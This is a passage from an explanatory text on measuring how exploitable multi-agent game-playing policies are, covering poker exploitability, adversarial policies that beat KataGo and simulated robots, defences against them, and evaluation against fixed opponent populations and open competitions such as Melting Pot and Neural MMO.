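Whether researchers can compute exploitability exactly depends on a game's structure as well as its size. Poker players see each other's bets, so researchers can shorten the computation by grouping states according to this shared information. Players of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe share almost no information, which leaves little to group states by. When no such shortcut exists, researchers have to train an opponent against the policy and use its results to estimate exploitability.

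### Reading an exploitability score

Johanson and colleagues compared exact exploitability scores with results from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. They measured exploitability in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, per game. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, had an exploitability of 300. Hyperborean, another entry, had only 135, yet it lost to Rockhopper by 3 in direct play. Professionals use a rule of thumb that a strong player should aim to win at least 50, so both programs had large theoretical weaknesses. Johanson and colleagues think an opponent would be unlikely to win as much as a program's exploitability without knowing its complete strategy in advance.

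An unexploitable policy may also fail to exploit weak opponents, as with uniform play in rock-paper-scissors. Another entry in the poker competition, PULPO, had an exploitability of 399 but won the event scored by total winnings against all entrants, because its designers had accepted more risk in return for bigger wins over weak players. Rudolph and colleagues observe, however, that in complex games a policy with low exploitability usually beats its opponents in practice, presumably because they make mistakes that hurt them against any competent player.

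A high exploitability score is harder to interpret than a low one. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* compares a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. The two have the same exploitability because a best response beats both every time, even though the first is much better at chess.

An exploitability score also applies only to the exact game in which it was calculated. Poker researchers long dealt with the size of Texas hold'em by solving a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical, then using the solution in the full game. Johanson and colleagues tracked exploitability as CFR solved two such simplified games. Exploitability in the full game fell quickly, then slowly rose, even as it kept falling in the simplified games. A researcher who measured it only in the simplified game would have kept training and made the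 policy more exploitable in the full game.

The guarantee disappears when there are more than two players or when the players' interests partly agree. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium policy secures the same value, so it doesn't matter if the players have different equilibria in mind. It does matter in the button game, where a left-presser and a right-presser score nothing together. Yet "both press left" and "both press right" would each get a perfect score of zero on a measure of how much either player could gain by deviating. Keeping the rewards zero-sum doesn't help once there is a third player. Suppose the button game also had a player who makes no choices and loses whatever points the partners gain. The rewards would sum to zero, but the partners could still fail by pressing different buttons.

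## Opponents trained to find a policy's weaknesses

Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> decision points, according to Timbers and colleagues, so nobody can calculate exactly how exploitable a Go program is. To estimate exploitability, researchers freeze the program's policy so that it stops learning, then train a second policy solely to beat it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) calls the trained opponent an adversarial policy, or adversary, and the frozen policy its victim.

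A frozen victim counts as part of the environment, so researchers can train the adversary with any single-agent reinforcement learning method. Gleave and colleagues argue that this set-up is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it. Anyone with a copy can then train an adversary against it for as long as they like. In their experiments, the adversaries could observe the victim's actions but not its network weights.

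### Why the result is a lower bound

Write π̂₁ for an adversary trained against the frozen policy π₂. On average it can't win more than a best response:

$$J(\hat{\pi}_1,\pi_2)\le\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)$$

Researchers approximate exploitability by training one adversary for each seat and putting the adversaries' returns into the exploitability formula. If the estimate is 0.3 in a game where the maximum is 1, the true value lies between 0.3 and 1, apart from sampling error in the test games. If the estimate is zero, the true value could still be anywhere from 0 to 1, because the researchers have learned only that these adversaries, with this training method and training time, found no weakness.

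Poker researchers used to estimate exploitability with local best response, which looks a few moves ahead and judges the resulting positions by a hand-written rule. Timbers and colleagues note that its estimates for a single no-limit poker policy ranged from −867 to 46 thousandths of a big blind per hand, depending on which bet sizes the search considered. A researcher who tried only the bet sizes that gave the lowest estimate would have seen local best response lose heavily to a policy that was beatable.

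### Strengthening the adversary with search

Timbers and colleagues' method, ISMCTS-BR, replaces the hand-written rule with a neural network and a deeper search. It builds on Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program simulates many continuations of the game before each move, focusing on the moves that have looked best so far. The network estimates the result when a simulation stops before the game ends.

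ISMCTS-BR uses the victim's actual policy to choose the victim's moves in its simulations, whereas the search in ordinary self-play models the opponent as choosing moves the way the program itself does. In a card game, the victim's hand is hidden, so each simulation starts by drawing a possible hand, weighted by how well it fits the victim's past actions, as in the Kuhn poker calculation. Earlier versions of this search skipped the weighting and therefore didn't converge to a best response, however long they ran.

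Timbers and colleagues checked the method in games where the exact answer is known. Against a random player, it won 98% of what an exact best response wins in Leduc poker and 90% in limit Texas hold'em, so even a strong adversary can miss a tenth of the possible winnings against a very weak player. Local best response won only 65% in limit Texas hold'em. Against a player who always calls, however, local best response came slightly closer to the exact value (99%, compared with 97% for the method), because its hand-written rule assumes an opponent who always calls.

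The method takes a lot of computing power. Each experiment used about 128 specialised chips to play games and four more to train the network. The method also needs the probabilities the victim assigns to its actions, although researchers can use an imitation of the victim if they accept a weaker bound. It does work against strong players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that it beat a copy of the Go program AlphaZero in 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search, and in 65% when AlphaZero searched 800 positions per move. They estimate that AlphaZero with that much search plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

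### Simulated robot contests

Gleave and colleagues had earlier attacked policies controlling humanoid robots in a physics simulator. Another team had trained these policies by self-play against older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In one contest, *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker, which had trained with the runner, won 47% of episodes. The adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over although nothing had touched it.

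A blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all each won less than 1% of episodes, so unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner. To test whether the runner's view of the adversary mattered, Gleave and colleagues then replaced the opponent's joint positions, which the runner normally receives, with fixed values typical of the start of an episode. The table gives the percentage of episodes that each blocker won.

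| Blocker | Runner observes the blocker | Runner gets fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but became almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary therefore won by controlling what the runner observed, and hardly obstructed the runner. The adversary's posture also produced activity in the runner's network very different from that in normal play.

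The attack did not always work so well. In a sumo contest, where a robot loses if it falls, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of episodes, less than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse when the wrestlers were four-legged "ants". Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because an ant's joints give the adversary fewer numbers to manipulate, 15 instead of 24. Four legs presumably also make a robot harder to topple, so the cause is uncertain.

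An obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary. This cut the adversary's win rate in *You Shall Not Pass* from 87% to around 10%, but a runner trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against the normal blocker. A runner trained against both kept most of its skill, though the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them. These won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying down where the runner would trip over them.

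### KataGo and the cyclic attack

The simulated robots played worse than people would, so their weaknesses might have been due to mediocre play. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which is far better than any human. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Researchers usually measure its search effort in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

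An adversary that starts with random weights loses nearly every game to KataGo at full strength, so it struggles to learn. Wang and colleagues therefore trained theirs first against an early version of KataGo from its public training archive. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a stronger version, and later they let the victim search more. Like Timbers and colleagues, they used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies during the adversary's search.

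The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until no move could change the outcome, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

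Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the corrected program. This adversary gets KataGo to surround a small enemy group with a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, well above what KataGo needs to beat the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour a move on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

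The adversary's high win rate against KataGo could mean that KataGo has a weakness or that the adversary is the better Go player. Wang and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by showing that amateurs beat the adversary. The results are intransitive, since the adversary beats KataGo, which beats even professionals.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap. People using the same idea have also beaten two other Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, though the adversary itself, which had not trained against either, won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

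### Three attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others.

The second defence was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

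For the third, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a different kind of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might cause it to evaluate large groups incorrectly. The new program uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers estimate that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

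All three defences did well against the original cyclic adversary. It never beat the KataGo versions that had trained on constructed positions. The program trained over nine rounds lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The transformer program, which had no special training, lost 2.5% of its games with 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows the computing used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the computing used to train the victim.

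| Defended program | New adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Cost of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | Non-cyclic | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Constructed positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Constructed positions, May 2024 | Same as above | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
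| Nine rounds | Same as above | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last compute figure is high because Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer program for only 563 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), while the original adversary had already used about 2,200. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took roughly 400 additional GPU-days, which is less than the program's own training took.

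A researcher who retested these programs only with the old adversary would have concluded that the defences worked. They did help a little. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds also made the program worse at ordinary Go, where the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games.

The non-cyclic adversary found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The others used variants of the cyclic attack, with rings or inner groups of a slightly different shape. An amateur would see little difference between the variants and could defend against all of them by capturing the inner group first. The transformer program lost to the same kind of attack, so convolutional networks can't fully explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect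 self-play, because when a program's opponent always shares its weakness, training does little to correct it.

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work, but finding the attacks takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them. They also cite ResTNet, a 2024 Go network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. It handled a set of cyclic positions better than a purely convolutional network of similar size, but remained vulnerable. As of these 2024 results, a Go program could learn to beat any particular adversary, but none of the programs that Tseng and colleagues attacked afresh withstood a newly trained one.

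### Fighting games and populations of opponents

Most strong Go programs train in much the same way, so testing them shows little about whether another training method would do better. In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared six methods in the video game *Street Fighter II*. They froze the highest-rated policy from each method and trained an adversary against it until the adversary stopped improving. Against an unexploitable policy, the adversary would have won about half the rounds. The adversaries won between 88% and 100% on average, depending on the method and on which side of the screen they played.

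Ordinary matches had suggested much larger differences between the methods than adversaries did. One of the best methods was league training, in which policies train against a growing collection of opponents, some of them specialised in exploiting the main policy. Among players on the left side, its top policy had an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 1,682, against 1,082 for a policy from a pair that simply learned against each other. A 600-point gap implies that the higher-rated player should win about 97% of the time, yet adversaries beat these two policies at similar rates, 94% and 96%. People could also beat the trained policies fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

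When adversaries win almost every round, the amount of training they needed to start winning can still show which policies are more fragile, even though their win rate can't. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) used this measure in Laser Tag, where two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with beams of light. The self-play victims trained for 25 million steps, and adversaries needed fewer than 15 million on average to start beating them, although some victims resisted much better than others that differed only in random seed.

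As a defence, Czempin and Gleave trained the main agent against a population of 20 to 80 opponents that differed only in their seeds and kept learning to beat it. Adversaries then needed more steps to overtake it, and generally more when the population was larger, though the results were noisy. Total training steps grow roughly in proportion to the population, reaching about two billion with 80 opponents, 81 times the 25 million used for self-play. The main agent trained for 25 million steps under both methods, so the comparison doesn't show how well self-play would do with as many total steps.

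In their second game, Simple Push, players move around a plane, and one of them knows which of two landmarks is the real target. The first attacks failed. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel through which the players could send each other one of 50 symbols. The symbols had no effect on movement, but adversaries could then exploit the self-play policies. Training a policy against a population of two opponents was enough to stop adversaries from doing better against it than an ordinary self-play opponent did, and larger populations brought no significant improvement.

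### Partners who refuse to work

Freezing all the players but one works with any number of players. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) built an approximate best response for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. Each turn, this opponent samples some candidate moves, tries them against sampled moves by the other six players, and keeps the one with the best estimated outcome. The paper's training method made agents less exploitable, but the agents remained fairly exploitable by this kind of opponent.

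The method fails when the players are supposed to cooperate. An adversary whose reward is the negative of its partner's can succeed by not doing its share or by getting in the way. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage because the adversary also ruins its own score in the game.

Their example works like the button game, but the adversary has an extra button that takes a point from both players. The adversary always presses it, so the victim gets −1 whatever it does. The test reveals no weakness the victim could correct, and the victim learns nothing from training against this adversary.

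Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that a co-player could have. If O<sub>i</sub> is the hostile goal of agent i, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi_i}\;O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_i\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i})\ \text{for some}\ \pi'_{-i}$$

where BR(π′<sub>−i</sub>) is the set of best responses to the imagined co-players π′<sub>−i</sub>. The extra button is never a best response, because pressing left or right can't score below zero. Against a victim that always presses left, the adversary now presses right, which would be sensible with a partner who also pressed right. The victim can improve by pressing right some of the time. If both keep learning, the victim ends up pressing each button half the time, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 with any rational partner.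 In a two-player zero-sum game the constraint changes nothing, since the most damaging opponent is already a best response to the victim.

The definition leaves a loophole. If a partner blocks the serving point in *Overcooked*, every policy scores zero and is therefore a best response to that partner, so even an idle adversary would count as rational. Lauffer and colleagues report that their trained adversaries avoided sabotage, perhaps because the training procedure also gives them a small reward for playing well with the victim.

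That procedure, Rational Policy Gradient, trains the adversary to score as highly as possible with a third agent, the manipulator, in a separate copy of the game. Only the manipulator is trained to lower the victim's score, and it can do so only by influencing what the adversary learns. At each update, the program calculates how the adversary would change after a few more learning steps with the manipulator, then runs this future adversary with the victim. It uses the result to adjust the manipulator so that the adversary's learning will lower the victim's score. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the adversary.

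In one *Overcooked* kitchen, a self-play policy scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a rational adversary. The policy relied on both cooks moving around the kitchen clockwise, and the adversary went counterclockwise, so they blocked each other. The adversary would do well with a partner that also went counterclockwise.

Lauffer and colleagues also ran different attacks on the same policies in a game where two agents, which can't see each other, score by collecting coins of the same colour. The regret attack in the table searches for a rational partner with which another agent does well and the victim does badly. The table gives the victims' average scores.

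| How the victim trained | End of training | Unrestricted attack | Rational attack | Regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary, using regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted adversary collected no coins, so every victim scored zero and the scores couldn't be used to compare them. The regret attack cut the self-play policy's score to 0.16, although the rational attack had barely affected it. With only the first two attacks, the self-play policy would have looked like the most robust of the three policies.

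Self-sabotage also misleads researchers who try to train a varied set of partners. One method, adversarial diversity, rewards policies for scoring well with themselves and badly with each other, on the assumption that low cross-play scores indicate different strategies. In the same *Overcooked* kitchen, its policies scored 240 with themselves and 1.25 with each other, but they had learned to stand in front of the plate dispenser whenever they were paired with a different policy. When Lauffer and colleagues added the rationality requirement, the policies scored 240 both with themselves and with each other, which suggests that this kitchen allows few incompatible strategies.

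## Fixed populations of opponents and open competitions

A trained adversary shows how badly a policy can do against one opponent built to beat it, but most opponents aren't built that way. KataGo loses to the cyclic attack but still beats professionals who play ordinary Go. Someone deciding whether to use a policy may care more about its ordinary play than its worst case. Researchers measure ordinary play by testing the policy against a fixed set of co-players and averaging the results. A set kept out of training and used only for testing is called a background population.

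A policy's average result against a set of opponents depends on which opponents are in the set. Ten near-identical programs together count ten times as much as one program with an unusual strategy, and a strategy that no opponent uses doesn't count at all.

### Scoring a player against 43 programs

In the rock-paper-scissors benchmark of Lanctot and colleagues, the 43 programs come from two contests that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. A match lasts 1,000 throws. Write G(π, b) for the points that player π wins from program b in an average match, minus the points it loses. The population return is the average over all the programs:

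$$\text{return}(\pi)=\frac{1}{43}\sum_{b}G(\pi,b)$$

The within-population exploitability is the amount that π loses to whichever program does best against it:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{b}\big[-G(\pi,b)\big]$$

The aggregate score is the first number minus the second. This weights them equally, though Lanctot and colleagues note that a tester could choose other weights.

| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
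|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
| PopRL | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| Uniform play | 0.00 | 9.31 | −9.31 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1,000.00 | −1,610.20 |

Iocaine Powder won the first contest. Greenberg, which extends Iocaine Powder with better ways of matching the current play to earlier throws, won the second. Chinchilla 70B, a language model not trained on the game, predicted the opponent's next move at each throw from the match history, and a short program played the move that beats the predicted one.

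The true exploitability of uniform play is zero. The measured value is 9.31 mainly because the formula takes the largest of 43 noisy averages, which is usually above zero by chance. Small differences in this column therefore mean little.

A single weak program can have a large effect on a player's population return. A player that quickly recognises the program that always throws rock can win nearly all 1,000 throws against it, which adds about 23 points to the return.

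Lanctot and colleagues designed PopRL, a reinforcement learning method, for the benchmark. In each training match, the learner plays against one of the 43 programs, drawn at random, or a second learner of the same kind. Playing the programs gives it practice at exploiting others, while the second learner can detect and exploit the first learner's habits. The network must also predict which opponent it is facing, which encourages it to learn to distinguish between them.

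PopRL's score places it between second and third among the programs, but it trained on the same 43 programs that produced the score, so they are not a background population for it. A related experiment gives an idea of how much this matters. A learner that trained against all the programs, without a second learner, reached a population return of about 220. When it trained against 33 of them and played the other ten, it averaged only 120 to 130 points a match over 50 different splits. Some of what it learned carried over to unfamiliar programs, but its return was more than two fifths lower.

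Learners that did not train against the programs did much worse. Pairs of standard learners that trained only against each other reached a population return of at most 18, barely better than playing at random.

### Exploiting others while staying unpredictable

To win consistently at rock-paper-scissors, a player has to predict the opponent's next throw and play the counter. But an opponent that works out how the player makes its predictions can anticipate the player's throws and beat it.

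Lanctot and colleagues measured this conflict using learners that adapt during a match. After each throw, one such learner calculates how much better each of the three actions would have done, adds the results to running totals, and favours the actions with the highest totals. Without a record of earlier throws, it keeps one set of totals for the whole match. With a record of both players' last throw, it keeps nine sets, one for each combination, and can learn that an opponent tends to throw paper after losing to scissors. With a record of the last two throws by both players, it keeps 81 sets.

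| Throws remembered | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.66 | 26.36 | 33.30 |
| 1 | 169.88 | 63.99 | 105.89 |
| 2 | 174.44 | 121.79 | 52.65 |

Letting the learner remember one throw almost triples its return. Remembering a second throw adds less than five points to the return but nearly doubles exploitability, because the learner's responses then form patterns that other programs can detect. Greenberg largely avoids this tradeoff between return and exploitability, at least against the other 42 programs.

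An opponent outside the group might still exploit Greenberg. To measure how much the group misses, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight opponents against each program, using two learning methods with four memory lengths, and kept the best result. On average, the 43 programs recovered 75.2% of the exploitability that the trained opponents found, and for most programs the share lay between 50% and 100%. Lanctot and colleagues mostly relied on the 43 programs, because playing existing programs against each other takes far less computation than training eight new ones. However, crude programs inflate the average. Constant rock, for example, loses all 1,000 throws under either measure, which doesn't show that the group would find a subtle weakness.

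### Co-players that nobody trained with

Programmers have written strong competition entries for only a few games. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, proposed training the test co-players instead. In their suite, Melting Pot, a substrate consists of a game's map, objects and rules, but not its players. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population of these trained co-players. Developers can train in the substrate by any method, but not with the background population, just as image classifiers aren't trained on their test images.

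The agents under test are called the focal population. Their score is the per-capita return, the average over the focal players alone:

$$\bar{R}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

N is the number of players, m the number of focal players and R<sub>i</sub> the return of player i. The marker c<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player. The tester draws each focal player's policy independently from the focal population, so a team can't rely on a fixed division of labour. The draw might produce two specialists in one job and none in another.

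*Melting Pot 2.0* expanded the suite to over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. One substrate, Allelopathic Harvest, is a field of 348 berry plants shared by 16 players. A third of the plants are red, a third green and a third blue. Players can eat ripe berries or replant unripe ones in another colour. In the standard version, half the players get two points for a red berry and one for any other, and the other half prefer green in the same way. On each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability

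$$p=5\times10^{-6}\times b$$

where b is the number of plants of its colour. At the start, b is 116 for every colour, and about one berry ripens somewhere in the field every five steps. If all 348 plants were the same colour, it would be about three berries every five steps. Everybody gains from a single-colour field, but the two groups disagree about the colour, and each player would rather eat while others do the planting.

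In one scenario, four focal players who prefer red join twelve background players who plant green. The designers picked the background players from a larger set of trained agents for their tendency to plant green. Four players have little chance of turning the field red against twelve. For a player who prefers red, the berries ripening in an all-green field are worth a total of about 0.6 points a step. The total would be about 0.4 if the four kept a quarter of the plants red and the rest were green, and it is about 0.27 in the original three-colour field. The four should therefore go along with green. Agents that learned to plant red in training, when half the players preferred red, could easily fail to do so.

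After the 2,000 steps, the tester averages the four focal players' returns and can report the twelve background players' rewards separately to see whether the focal players harmed them.

Scenarios like this one, in which focal players are the minority, test whether agents can fit in with the other players' conventions. Others make focal players the majority and test whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar players are present. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for both with the example of a self-driving car maker, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be rare or common on the road. They also fill some games entirely with copies of one policy, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

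Some co-players are hard to produce by ordinary training because no simple reward leads to the desired behaviour. For these, *Melting Pot 2.0* combines a network trained to pursue any of several goals it is given with a short hand-written program that switches between goals. One such agent helps to clean a river only when it sees others cleaning.

### What the Melting Pot scores hide

The designers tested three training methods, running each for a billion steps per agent. On several groups of games, including the cooking games, the agents scored about as well as random players when they played with the background populations. The designers also tried rewarding agents for the whole group's average return. These agents did worse overall than self-interested ones, but only they did significantly better than random play in the river game, where berries stop growing unless somebody cleans the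 water.

To compare games with different reward scales, the designers rescaled the results in each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. They included random players as a rough lower limit and agents trained directly on the test scenario as a rough upper limit. *Melting Pot 2.0* lists cases where this went wrong. In one cooking scenario, the random player beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent co-players. In a coin-collecting game, random play was so bad that every trained agent seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. If random play scores −100 and the best of several uncooperative agents scores 2, for example, an agent that scores 0 gets a rescaled score of 0.98, even if cooperation would have scored 50.

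A public contest later used the suite. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, report that 23 teams took part and that the final round used 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. Most entries played 80 episodes of each scenario. According to the organisers, the winner used a hand-written policy tailored to each game. This fit the spirit of the suite, which leaves training methods open, but it makes the winning score poor evidence that any general method produces cooperative agents.

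Tešić and colleagues replaced the single score with a profile of abilities. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social demands it makes, such as following a convention or returning a favour, and the analysis used seven of these labels. The model predicts an entry's average score in a scenario as a product of seven factors:

$$\Lambda=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\lambda_j,\qquad \lambda_j=\begin{cases}\theta_j & \text{if the scenario makes demand } j\\ \rho & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

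θ<sub>j</sub> is the entry's ability to meet demand j, and ρ is a base rate that covers everything else. Suppose an entry has a base rate of 0.95, an ability of 0.8 at joining an established group and 0.5 at following conventions. The model predicts a score of 0.70 where there are no social demands, and 0.31 where there are both of these. Since the factors multiply, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another.

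Entries with high overall scores tended to have high base rates. Some lower-scoring entries had clearly higher estimates for following conventions and for reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation had no benefit.

The profiles are less certain than the scores they replace. Some demands appear in only a few scenarios, and the analysis left out several entries because the labels predicted their performance badly. It kept only demands that were associated with lower scores. It also didn't account for differences between the games, so a high base rate could partly reflect skill at particular games.

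### New tasks, maps and opponents at once

In an open competition, entrants supply one another's test population. Several competitions have used Neural MMO, the 128-player survival game introduced earlier. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 contest, which drew 1,679 submissions. Entrants submitted policies for a team of eight. The teams played against built-in opponents in early rounds, then shared a world with 15 teams from other entrants in the main competition.

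The built-in opponents got harder in stages, and 48 teams passed the first stage. Six teams submitted policies that were convincingly better than the strongest one the organisers had trained. Of the top five entries, two followed hand-written rules, two used reinforcement learning and one combined both. Chen and colleagues observe that rule-based entries worked sooner but coped less well with complex opponents. They also found that entries with the same score could have quite different strategies and weaknesses. This variety makes the 20 policies they selected for release more useful as test opponents than 20 versions of the winner would be.

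The 2023 Neural MMO competition added unfamiliar tasks. Each agent received a task at the start of an episode, such as acquiring an item or reaching a certain skill level, and the score was the percentage of tasks completed. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* reports 1,297 training tasks and 63 test tasks, with an exact overlap of only 2.1%. To let a policy handle new tasks, the organisers used a language model to convert each task's program code into a list of numbers that the policy took as input, with similar code producing similar numbers. Training was limited to eight hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

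In the final stage, nine policies each controlled 14 agents on 256 new maps. The table compares this stage with the first, in which each policy played only with copies of itself.

| Entry | Tasks completed among its own copies | Tasks completed among rival policies |
|---|---|---|
| Takeru | 17.09% | 25.21% |
| Yao Feng | 16.56% | 24.88% |
| Saidinesh | 10.65% | 12.56% |
| Mori | 8.84% | 10.61% |
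| Jimyhzhu | 8.14% | 10.07% |
| Organisers' baseline | 5.98% | 6.39% |

The organisers named Takeru and Yao Feng joint winners. Each policy made about 25,000 attempts at tasks in the final, and chance alone can easily produce a gap of a third of a percentage point. Both winners completed about four times as many tasks as the baseline and twice as many as the entry in third place.

These six policies ranked in the same order in both stages, so playing with copies would have been enough to rank them. The order may have stayed the same because survival is useful whoever else is in the game. Across 86 submissions, the rankings by average lifespan and by tasks completed had a correlation of 0.91.

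The winners' own accounts are consistent with this. They mostly describe fixing how the network handled its inputs, training on more than 1,000 maps, and removing training aids that would be absent from the test, such as reduced damage from hunger. Neither account describes a special method for dealing with unfamiliar opponents. Because tasks, maps and opponents changed together, the final scores can't show which of the three caused the most trouble.

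### A tournament whose winner lost to its designer

Most competitions end after a few rounds, and later methods are never tested against the same opponents. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) sets up a recurring tournament to avoid this. Two teams of five fight on a small map until one has 20 points. Every team has the same five interdependent roles, including a healer and a scout.

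The tournament keeps a field of nine entrants. A newcomer submits a training program, which the organisers run once within a fixed budget. The resulting policy then plays 200 games against each of the nine on maps it has never seen. If its rating is higher than the lowest in the field, it replaces that entrant. The organisers release every entrant for others to train against, so a policy can keep its place only by beating opponents that appeared after its own training ended. A single rating per entrant can't represent cyclic results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

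The opening season, in October 2026, had only six learned policies and three scripted opponents, all from Hawili and colleagues. The first outside entries are due in January 2027. All six learned policies finished above the scripted ones. The top policy, trained with recurrent IPPO, won 579 of its 600 games against the scripted opponents. It had trained against two of the three, so only 200 of the 600 games were against a script that was new to it.

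Three further tests revealed weaknesses that the rating doesn't show. Hawili and colleagues designed eight nearly lost positions, each with a winning line they had checked by computer. The nine entrants won 23 of 18,432 attempts, no better than random play. Evidently, an entrant could rank highly without the planning needed to win from these positions.

In the second test, the researchers replaced one member of the winning team with an agent from another method. Of 25 such replacements, 24 made the team worse, by 0.8 to 7.2 points a game. The other four agents kept to their usual positions and didn't adapt. Replacements that stood farther from their teammates than others in the same role hurt the team more, partly because some abilities only help players nearby. Agents from the second-ranked method were among the worst replacements, so an agent's own strength did not reliably predict how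 well the team would do with it.

In the third test, the game's lead developer controlled all five characters and beat the tournament-winning policy 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. No program had beaten that policy by more than 14 points in 960 games on the same maps. The developer used 89% of the characters' special abilities within four steps of a teammate using one. For the policy, the figure was 57%, about what random timing would produce, because each of its agents decides separately.

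Three games against the person who designed the rules, played with unlimited time to think, show that the best policy in the field was far from the best possible play. They are weak evidence of how ordinary players would do.

The developer also played three games alongside four of the policy's agents. The mixed team won two, but the developer gave the partnership the lowest possible marks for fluency and trust. Win counts alone would not have shown this problem.

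### Rivals for the same customers

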